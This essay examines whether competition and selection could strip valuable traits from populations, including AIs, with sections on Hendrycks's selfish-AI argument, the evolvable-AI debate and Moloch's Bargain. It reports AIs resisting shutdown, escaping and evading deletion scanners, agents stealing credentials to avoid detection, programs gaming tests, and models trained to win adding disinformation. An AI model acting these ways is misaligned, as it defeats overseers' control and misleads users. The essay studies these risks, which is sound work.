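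Suppose a lineage spends a little on music and multiplies by 1.10 each period. A rival lineage spends nothing on it, multiplies by 1.11, and starts with 1 per cent of the population. After $t$ periods, the ratio of rivals to musicians is

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.11}{1.10}\right)^{t}$$

The rivals reach half the population after about 508 periods and 99 per cent after about 1,016. The musicians' share falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point in the first period and is still 91 per cent after 250, so anyone watching until then would probably conclude that music would survive.

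| Length of a period | Rivals reach half | Rivals reach 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A human generation (25 years) | 12,700 years | 25,400 years |
| A year | 508 years | 1,016 years |
| A day | 17 months | 2.8 years |
| An hour | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

Written history covers about 200 human generations, in which the rivals would have grown from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. So a disadvantage of this size could have existed since the first cities without anyone noticing. But a computer program can copy itself in minutes, and it doesn't always need new hardware, because an owner can delete one program and run another on the same chips.

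The example assumes that copies are perfect. If slightly more than one in 111 of the rivals' copies took up music each period, the rivals would lose their advantage and never become common. Human children differ from their parents far more often than that, including children raised in the Quiverfull movement.

It also assumes that growth has no limit, although the musicians multiply by about $10^{21}$ in 508 periods. With a limit, their number falls as well as their share of the population.

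Finally, the example assumes that each lineage grows at a fixed rate whatever the other does. If the rivals instead live off something the musicians produce, their advantage will shrink as they spread. Suppose their growth rate falls steadily from 1.11 when they are rare to 1.09 when they are the whole population. They will stop gaining at half the population, where their rate equals the musicians' 1.10, and the music will survive.

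### Selection against the population

Interactions can also make things much worse. Biologists speak of evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that drives it extinct.

W. D. Hamilton worked out an extreme case in 1967, in which a mutant Y chromosome gets into all of a male's offspring, so that he has only sons. The mutant starts in one male out of a thousand. There are also a thousand females, and each mates with a random male and has two children who survive. A mutant male has two sons where a normal male has one on average, so the mutant chromosome is fitter than the normal one in every generation until the last, and the ratio of mutants to normal males doubles each generation. After ten generations, mutants make up just over half the males and there are about 400 females left. After fourteen there are one or two females, and soon after that the population dies out.

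House mice carry a milder version, a gene variant called the t-allele. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo 1997), a set of lecture notes, reports that a male with one copy passes it to 85 to 95 per cent of his sperm, instead of the usual half. A male with two copies is sterile. Richard Lewontin calculated that the t-allele should reach a frequency of 70 per cent, but the observed frequency was 36 per cent. It was lower because mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and when both are sterile the group dies out, along with its t-alleles.

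In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed something similar in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When it starves, its cells gather and some turn into hardy spores. The researchers mixed normal bacteria with cheats, which form more than their share of the spores in such mixtures. In some mixtures the cheats persisted, in others they died out, and in some the whole population went extinct.

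The best-known experiments are Michael Wade's with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade kept many separate populations and selected among them every 37 days by number of adults. In one treatment the largest populations founded the next round, and in another the smallest did. In a control series he did not select among populations, so beetles competed only within their own. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

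The control populations, which underwent no selection between populations, shrank from an average of over 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this decline to selection among individuals, though inbreeding in such small populations may account for some of it.

Much of the difference between the treatments came from cannibalism. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* attributes the evolution of population size in flour beetles to larvae that eat eggs. A larva that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and has fewer competitors later, but the population shrinks. Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism was less common in the populations selected for large size than in those selected for small size.

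Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, used these beetles as an example in his 2007 essay "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism". In the early 1960s some biologists, most famously V. C. Wynne-Edwards, thought that animals limit their own breeding so that their group won't run out of food. Yudkowsky argued that they expected restraint because it was the solution they themselves found most appealing. When Wade selected for small populations, he got beetles that ate each other's young. In a companion essay, "Evolving to Extinction", Yudkowsky argued against the common belief that evolution works for the good of the species.

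This is a strong argument against predicting the results of selection by asking what would be nice, but it doesn't show that the results are usually nasty. When Wade selected for large populations in beetles from the same stock, the beetles became less cannibalistic.

Selecting individuals for a desirable trait can reduce that trait in later generations. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, by an advocate of group selection, describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried two ways of getting more eggs from caged hens. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because the best layers had succeeded by attacking the hens around them. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations. Similarly, *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting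 individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves. Perhaps the selected plants had large leaves because they crowded out their neighbours, and their offspring had to grow beside other plants that did the same.

In both cases the selection part of Price's equation was positive, because the parents had more eggs or larger leaves than average. The second part was negative and larger in magnitude, because their offspring had worse neighbours.

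### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers whether evolution could remove everything people value while it continues to produce more complex and intelligent beings. He calls the opposite belief, that past progress gives good grounds for expecting more, the Panglossian view. (Dr Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, insists that all is for the best.)

One of his objections is that past progress may have been luck, which people can't rule out by looking at their own history. He spends most of the paper on another objection, that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the same process might not keep producing things worth having.

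Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, which are much like Hanson's ems. Engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that rents arithmetic when it does its accounts is more efficient than one that maintains its own. Parts that meet a common standard can work with more other parts, so minds become more standardised. Eventually an upload can hire a module that examines its goals and makes its personal decisions. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, which Bostrom compares to people knitting their own cardigans, but they lose out over time.

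The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society" and considers it a catastrophe because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

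In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have stopped doing anything for its own sake. People enjoy jokes, love, dancing and philosophy because the tastes behind them were adaptive for our ancestors. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that these tastes will always be adaptive. The fittest life in the future might be constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

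This sort of stripping down has happened in a laboratory. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a test tube with everything it needed to multiply, and kept moving samples to fresh tubes. Shorter strands took less time to copy. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, including the parts it needed to infect a cell, which it could do without because the test tube supplied what a cell would have. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares these strands to AIs that win because they aren't burdened with respect for human life and property.

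Bostrom argues that people haven't already gone the same way because we are out of equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his free time donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. We evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to keep us reproducing before contraception. If technology stopped changing, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a dislike of birth control. Cultural change might raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman. Our slow reproduction has also protected us, but it wouldn't protect uploads or AIs.

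Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive among competing AIs as ways to show off ability. Apparent waste can be useful in evolution because a peacock's tail, for instance, shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and art or humour may similarly show off a good brain. But much display in nature is for attracting mates, and a program that copies itself doesn't need a mate. A buyer who wants to know how capable a mind is could also hire an auditor to inspect it. Even if display survived, it might not be the kind we value. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

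Bostrom also distinguishes two ways that the beings who still enjoy life could lose. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive as an ever smaller part of a growing world, like the musicians when there is no ceiling. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, even though many people would be content with it, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. But he accepts that unconscious robots could be good for conscious beings if the robots created more resources than they took.

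Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think that these futures are the default, or that they are not. If they are, he believes that only a singleton could prevent them. His argument removes the grounds for confidence in natural progress, but he doesn't estimate how likely the loss is. The first scenario also requires minds to divide neatly into separate modules, and he admits they might not. An arithmetic module may have to fit the language module it works with, and both may have to fit whatever makes the decisions. The most efficient unit could then be roughly as complex as a human mind.

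### Progress before the frontier

Competition and comfort have increased together for two centuries, which seems to conflict with the argument that competition destroys value. One explanation is that we have been far from the limits of efficiency. Imagine a graph with value on one axis and competitiveness on the other, and a point for every way a society could organise itself. The frontier is the line of points where a society can increase one only by giving up some of the other. Well inside it, many changes improve both, as when a better plough gives a farmer more grain and a free afternoon.

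Suppose two workshops compete, and each worker has 100 waking hours a week. Workers in the first have good tools and make two units an hour. They take 50 hours off and make 100 units each. Workers in the second have poor tools and make one unit an hour. They take 40 hours off and make 60 units each. The first workshop wins, and as it expands, average leisure rises. Then the second workshop gets the same tools. Its workers now make 120 units each, against 100 in the first, so it starts to win and average leisure falls.

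In Price's terms, the slope of fitness on leisure was positive at first because leisure went with good tools. Once the tools were the same, the slope turned negative. Leisure had reduced fitness all along, but the difference in tools hid this effect.

So past progress could give way to loss well before anyone reaches a physical limit. This only requires competitors to have the same methods, which may happen sooner with software than it did with ploughs, since a company can copy a program overnight or rent the one its rival uses. But new inventions would make methods differ again, and as long as they keep coming, a competitor with better methods can have some leisure without falling behind.

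The graph alone doesn't show which way a society will move once it reaches the frontier. It could give up some competitiveness to gain value, and people who can enforce an agreement might do so. The argument holds only if selection pushes societies to give up value for competitiveness instead. The frontier may also be very distant. Plants have photosynthesised for hundreds of millions of years, and most crops still store only a per cent or two of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them.

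History doesn't help much in choosing between the frontier argument and natural progress, because both predict that conditions should have improved so far. In the rich countries, the normal working week fell from more than 60 hours in 1870 to about 40. That could be because better machines let people produce enough in less time, or because workers used unions and votes to get shorter hours. A better test would compare industries where all firms use the same methods with industries where they don't. Garment factories in many countries use similar sewing machines and compete largely on price, and their working conditions are notoriously bad. This fits the frontier argument, but poor countries with weak labour laws do much of the world's sewing, which could also explain the bad conditions.

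### Whether consciousness costs anything

Leisure takes time that a competitor could use for something else, but it is much less clear that consciousness takes up time or any other resource.

Consciousness may come with intelligence. Perhaps any system that can model itself and its surroundings well enough to deal with new problems is conscious. If so, an unconscious rival with the same abilities would be impossible, and competition couldn't remove consciousness without removing those abilities too. The psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory is roughly consistent with this idea. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. A mind that has to apply everything it knows to an unfamiliar problem would probably need something similar.

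The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory supports the opposite conclusion. It holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect each other, and that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If he is right, consciousness could disappear even if it were not a competitive disadvantage. Companies would move work from brains to chips because chips are cheaper, and the chips would do that work with almost no consciousness.

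Human evidence doesn't settle this. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to objects there much more accurately than chance. So some vision works without awareness. But they rarely use this ability unless somebody asks them to guess. Their lack of awareness might explain this, or the damage could have caused the two problems separately.

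Evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was either useful or a by-product of something useful. This is reasonable evidence about brains but weaker evidence about machines because, as Bostrom points out, minds like ours may be the best design only for something made of neurons. It therefore gives little support to the e/acc claim that "zombie" intelligences would lose out.

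If consciousness neither helps nor hinders a system in competition, selection wouldn't remove it but wouldn't protect it either. An engineer who redesigned the system to save memory might remove its consciousness by accident, and performance tests wouldn't reveal the loss.

Pleasure raises a different problem, since selection may keep it but control how much of it there is. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether an uploaded worker would enjoy constant work. He warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves in that position, because someone who can edit the worker's mind can also change how the work feels. Owners will make workers cheerful or slightly anxious, depending on which gets more done. Natural selection seems to have regulated pleasure in much the same way. The pleasure of a meal fades, probably because an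 animal that stayed content would not look for the next one.

Pleasure and pain could each survive wherever they motivate useful work. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might be happy with a universe full of workers who love making tiny improvements, but someone who also cares about friendship or art would find most of what they value missing.

If consciousness does put an AI at a disadvantage, even a tiny disadvantage could be decisive. At one part in ten thousand per period, a conscious lineage that starts with 99 per cent of the population falls to half in about 46,000 periods, which is just over five years if a period is an hour. But selection reliably overcomes luck only when the disadvantage is larger than roughly one divided by the number of competitors. A disadvantage that small would eventually make a difference among millions of independent programs. If the competitors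 were instead a dozen companies, each with its own kind of AI, a lawsuit or a lucky product launch would matter far more, and whether the AIs were conscious would depend mostly on what the companies chose to build.

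## Whether AIs would evolve by natural selection

Companies may choose what kind of AI to build, but they have to sell it, and their rivals copy whatever sells. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is enough for natural selection to shape AI. He expects the most influential AIs to end up selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

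### How selfish AIs could win

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection. AIs will vary, because an army and an advertiser want different things from them. New AIs will resemble old ones, because developers adapt existing models or reuse their designs and training data. And some AIs will spread more than others. These conditions don't require exact copying. For example, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the technology behind Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a rival's product.

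Selection of this kind may be harmless while people do the selecting, but Hendrycks thinks competition will gradually remove them from the process. In his scenario, a company at first checks its AI's work carefully. After months or years without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money and the company drops them. It also stops giving detailed instructions and simply asks for a new marketing campaign, for which the AI may need a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind. Eventually AIs develop the next AIs, and the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

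He thinks the least scrupulous AIs will do best in these conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less careful company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can occasionally make more money by breaking the law. An AI that persuades its overseers never to switch it off will also last longer than one that doesn't.

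Something is "selfish" here if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. The lancet liver fluke gets into cattle by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, and male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered so that the mothers will mate sooner. Hendrycks stretches the word much further, writing that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, even though it may be doing exactly what its owner asked. The prediction that selection will favour selfish AIs therefore covers both a good accounting program and a machine that prevents anyone from switching it off, and evidence that selection favours the first is not evidence that it favours the second.

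Selection can also produce altruism. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither mechanism would protect people from much more capable AIs, because AIs would be more like each other than like people and would gain little by trading favours with such slow partners. He accepts that a varied group often makes better decisions than a single expert, but doesn't think adding people to a group of much more capable AIs would improve its decisions.

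### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only the minimum for evolution by natural selection. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 arranged evolving populations along several dimensions, from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. These include how accurately parents copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and whether the winners owe their success to their own traits or to luck. Empires are a marginal case because some grow at the expense of others but they don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without changing.

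On Boudry and Friederich's account, AI is a long way from the clear cases.

| | Wild animals | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
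| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

They think selection is much weaker when ideas pass freely between lineages. A company with a failing product can adopt a rival's design instead of disappearing. But this protects companies more than values. In the example of the polluted lake, the other farmers began copying Steve and disconnecting their filters long before anyone went bankrupt.

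Lewontin's conditions hold whether leopards or a farmer determine which goats reproduce. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives this as his reason for ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich think this is his main mistake, because the evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes from wild animals.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AIs are in much the same position. People decided to build and release GPT-5, which didn't arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. People will probably also weed out AIs that show signs of deceit or of seeking power.

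A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. But those AIs would be dangerous because of what their owners wanted, not because they put their own survival first.

A clever AI might realise which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would need to be selfish already to have a reason to pretend, so pretending can't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to explain this, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and correcting it.

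Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks is good, but selfish behaviour could also arise from an AI's goals. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument out of their paper because it doesn't involve evolution. But selection could then preserve the behaviour without having to create it gradually.

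They also doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to blind selection when they could plan their own development. That seems right for one AI but doesn't follow for many. The fish farmers could all foresee what would happen to the lake. Similarly, each AI might plan its own next version well while none controls what AIs in general become.

### Aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich give two examples of dangerous technologies that became safer in a competitive economy. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting the accidents, though critics once predicted that competition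 would erode its safety standards.

Aviation fits the pattern of the English hospitals, where competition improved care once patients could see how good it was. It helps that an unsafe airline harms its own customers. Even so, Boeing hurried its 737 MAX to market to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The nuclear example is weaker because many reactors belonged to state companies or to utilities with a local monopoly, so their record is better evidence about regulation than about competition.

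Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in many ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and although they sometimes got poisonous potatoes, their selection wasn't blind. The comparison with crops leaves out the difficulty that an AI may be able to tell when somebody is testing it.

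Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become feral, as animals do when they escape and breed on their own, if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. After many generations, such AIs might seek dominance and aggressively resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about how likely AIs are to start copying themselves and competing in this way.

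### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *PNAS* that AIs could soon undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve in this way. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone designing it.

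Software has evolved in experiments without a breeder. *Tierra*, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves imperfectly and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs spread because they copied themselves faster. Parasites that used other programs to reproduce appeared next, followed by parasites of those parasites, programs with immunity, and eventually cooperation. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes similar experiments that produced parasites, predators and programs that helped each other.

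These experiments show that blind selection works in software and produces cooperation as well as cheating. But Ray designed his environment so that programs often still worked after random changes, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. A language model that can rewrite code may remove this obstacle, because its changes aren't random.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving coding problems, so people still guide the selection as breeders do.

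The PNAS paper also questions the comparison with farm animals. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals for traits that didn't help them escape human control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AIs escape it. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess is useless outside chess, while an AI that gets better at finding security holes could use that ability against its owner. Boudry is right that the AI would also need a reason to do so. Evolution can supply something that works like a reason even without intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

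The most worrying part of the paper concerns attempts to remove AIs that have escaped. Any imperfect method selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and ten of them can hide from a scanner that deletes 99.9 per cent of the others. One scan leaves those ten and about a thousand ordinary copies. If the survivors multiply back to a million, about 9,900 of them can hide, and after another scan they make up 91 per cent of the survivors. If the scanner deleted only half the ordinary copies, it would take 17 scans for the copies that can hide to become a majority. So unless it is perfect, a better scanner makes resistance spread faster, though it also leaves fewer copies in which resistance could first appear.

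Ordinary evolution would have to wait for the right mutation. An article by the biologist Rob Brooks, reprinted by Stuff, describes a suggestion that an AI could instead predict which abilities it needs to survive and find code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they take up useful genes from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing makes AI less Darwinian, but it could also help an escaped AI adapt faster.

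Müller and his co-authors conclude that the reproduction of AIs must remain under complete, central human control. Their reasoning supports such a strict rule, but the rule would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download and modify.

### The argument in July

*PNAS* published a letter from Boudry on 2 July, together with a reply. In a longer version of his argument, Boudry responds to the paper's claim that downloadable models have so many users, each selecting for something different, that the process looks more like ecology than breeding. He answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He says some users will certainly select for bad things, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the resulting harm to human intentions.

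Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that the more complex AIs become, the more their breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines and installed copies there. They accept that this is not yet evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem possible.

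They also argue that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that excessive caution can kill people too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks might call for a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs.

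Boudry mainly argues that today's AIs have nothing at stake. A moth has more offspring if its wing markings fool birds, but a language model that deceives someone gains nothing, he says, because how far it spreads doesn't depend on the deception.

An AI that fools its testers may well spread further than one that doesn't. *The artificial life lesson*, an essay on evolved software, describes how researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. GenProg made changes to the program and kept whichever version passed the most tests. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which counts as ordered. The program had no intention of deceiving anyone, but it survived despite being useless. As Boudry notes, developers correct such failures when they find them, so the danger comes mainly from the ones they miss.

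Boudry thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long struggle like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, gives him some support. It finds that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, though many have managed it. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but parasites need their hosts alive. An AI might have a similar reason for restraint while it needed people to run power stations and chip factories, but it would lose that reason once machines could run them.

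### Whether buyers are breeders

Much of the disagreement is about who decides which AIs multiply. In a market, buyers make much of that decision. Their choices resemble what Darwin called unconscious selection, an intermediate case between natural selection and deliberate breeding, in which people keep their best animals and change the breed without planning to. A company that picks the AI that sells the most insurance is likewise only choosing a product, but such choices shape what AIs in general will be like without anyone planning it.

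Boudry argues that a variety of buyers makes it less likely that all AIs will develop the same unpleasant character, just as people have bred many different kinds of dogs. The argument works when buyers have different aims. Pet owners keep breeds as different as poodles and bulldogs because they don't need to outdo each other, but people who race dogs do, and they mostly race greyhounds. Companies that compete for the same customers are more like the racers, whatever their managers prefer.

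A breeder with complete control may still not get what he wants. When William Muir bred from his best-laying hens, he got fewer eggs, because he had scored the hens on something they could get at each other's expense. A company may make the same mistake by keeping whichever AI sales agent brings in the most money, if agents can bring in more by misleading customers or sabotaging other agents. The company can score its own agents as a group, as Muir did with whole cages of hens, but it has no reason to count the harm they do to other companies.

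Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study what happens when evolving agents direct their own improvement by means of a faulty test. In their model, each generation faces one of two conditions, the first with probability $p$. A share $f$ of a lineage is ready for the first condition and the rest for the other, and only those who are ready reproduce. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if $f=p$. Otherwise the growth it loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

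$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Agents that generate many variants of themselves and keep the best reach their target sooner. But if $p$ is 0.7 and the test rewards getting $f$ to 0.5, trying more variants only gets the lineage to the wrong $f$ faster. The lineage would typically shrink by about 8 per cent per generation relative to one with the right $f$, and after 50 generations it would typically be less than 2 per cent as large.

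Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake, though perhaps slowly. Debates about AI risk rarely treat natural selection as a corrective. But the correction favours whatever grows fastest, so it helps people only if they want that too.

Competition can harm a population that is entirely under human control, as it has with meat chickens. In an experiment by Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed on the same feed. Such fast growth often causes leg and heart problems. This happened even though nobody wanted lame chickens and the chickens didn't become selfish, because farmers who raised slower-growing birds had higher costs. If AIs turn out to be capable of suffering, domestication might not protect them any better than it protected chickens.

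Boudry and Friederich therefore have a good reply to the prediction that market competition will by default produce AIs that put their own survival first. Their reply is much weaker against the premise that many AIs will compete and that people will copy the winners, because this can happen without blind selection. In the same way, the fish farmers could ruin the lake while foreseeing the result.

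### When a program becomes a lineage

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask whether an AI system could become a lineage. They would check for five things:

1. It can start new copies of itself.
2. Changes to its memory, tools or code carry over to later copies.
3. It has some way of producing new variants, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models.
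4. Something, such as profit or the ability to avoid deletion, makes some variants more successful than others.
5. It has access to places where it can act, such as cloud servers.

They would also make developers keep records of each system's descent and stop AIs from obtaining cloud computing on their own.

An agent that keeps notes between jobs and can start other agents has several of these properties, even if its owner can switch it off at any time. The list therefore identifies systems that could evolve in the wild, but it would take further evidence to show that one has begun to evolve.

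One sign that AIs were evolving by natural selection would be that their population grew without human help. Let $R$ be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody deletes it. If a copy lasts five days on average and installs itself somewhere new every ten days, $R$ is 0.5 and the population dies out. If copies lasted more than ten days on average, $R$ would exceed 1 and the population would grow. Many computer viruses have spread this way, so growth alone would not be enough evidence. Copies would also have to inherit differences that affect how many copies they make.

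A reader of Boudry's blog argued that OpenAI's agents had already blurred the line when they broke into Hugging Face in July, because they stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. The agents did escape their owner's control for a time. But there is no public evidence that the agents that hid best left more descendants than the rest, or that later AIs inherited their methods, so the escape does not seem to have involved evolution.

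The clearest sign of a shift would be the spread of a trait that developers and customers were all trying to remove. But a faulty test can also spread a trait that nobody wants, as GenProg's did. Developers could tell the two cases apart by changing the test. If the trait then became rarer over the next few versions, they would still control the selection, though poorly. If it kept spreading because variants with it were harder to delete, they would have lost that control.

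## What experiments with competing language models show

What a real market rewards is hard to change because no single person decides it, but researchers can choose what a simulation rewards. Since 2024, several groups have put language models into small simulated markets, fisheries and gift-giving games to see how competition affects the models.

Experiments with competing language models can test three things. Researchers can reward a model for winning and see whether its behaviour gets worse. They can put several agents in a group and see whether the group falls into a trap, where every agent does worse than if all had held back. Or they can let successful agents replace unsuccessful ones and see how the population changes. Only replacement involves selection among agents, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

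### "Moloch's Bargain"

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Every task included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

The audience was a language model too. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters with short biographies, who read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. (The characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

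El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two messages about the same product, and they trained it further on the one that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of both messages, so that it could learn why one won.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new items in each setting. They measured success by how often a trained model beat its untrained self, so 50 per cent is a tie. To measure misbehaviour, they gave GPT-4o the source and the message and asked whether the message had a particular fault. These are the results for text feedback:

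| Setting | Model | Contests won | Fault | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
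| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training on text feedback, it praised the case's soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, a trained model gave the death toll as 80, but the article said at least 78.

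El and Zou's abstract makes the effect look larger than the table does. They report that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 per cent, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. They also pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these are results for Llama under two different training methods. The sales gain came after rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive pitches by only 5.7 per cent, and the 14 per cent rise came after text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

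Many of the changes are also small in absolute terms. Qwen's deceptive pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in its misleading social media posts from about 17 to 49. But by a rough calculation, the next clearest change in the table is an improvement. Llama's misleading posts fell from about 80 to 57 while it won more contests.

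El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win. On average, populism rose by 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, while election disinformation stayed the same. Encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So whether a model gets worse seems to depend on what its audience rewards.

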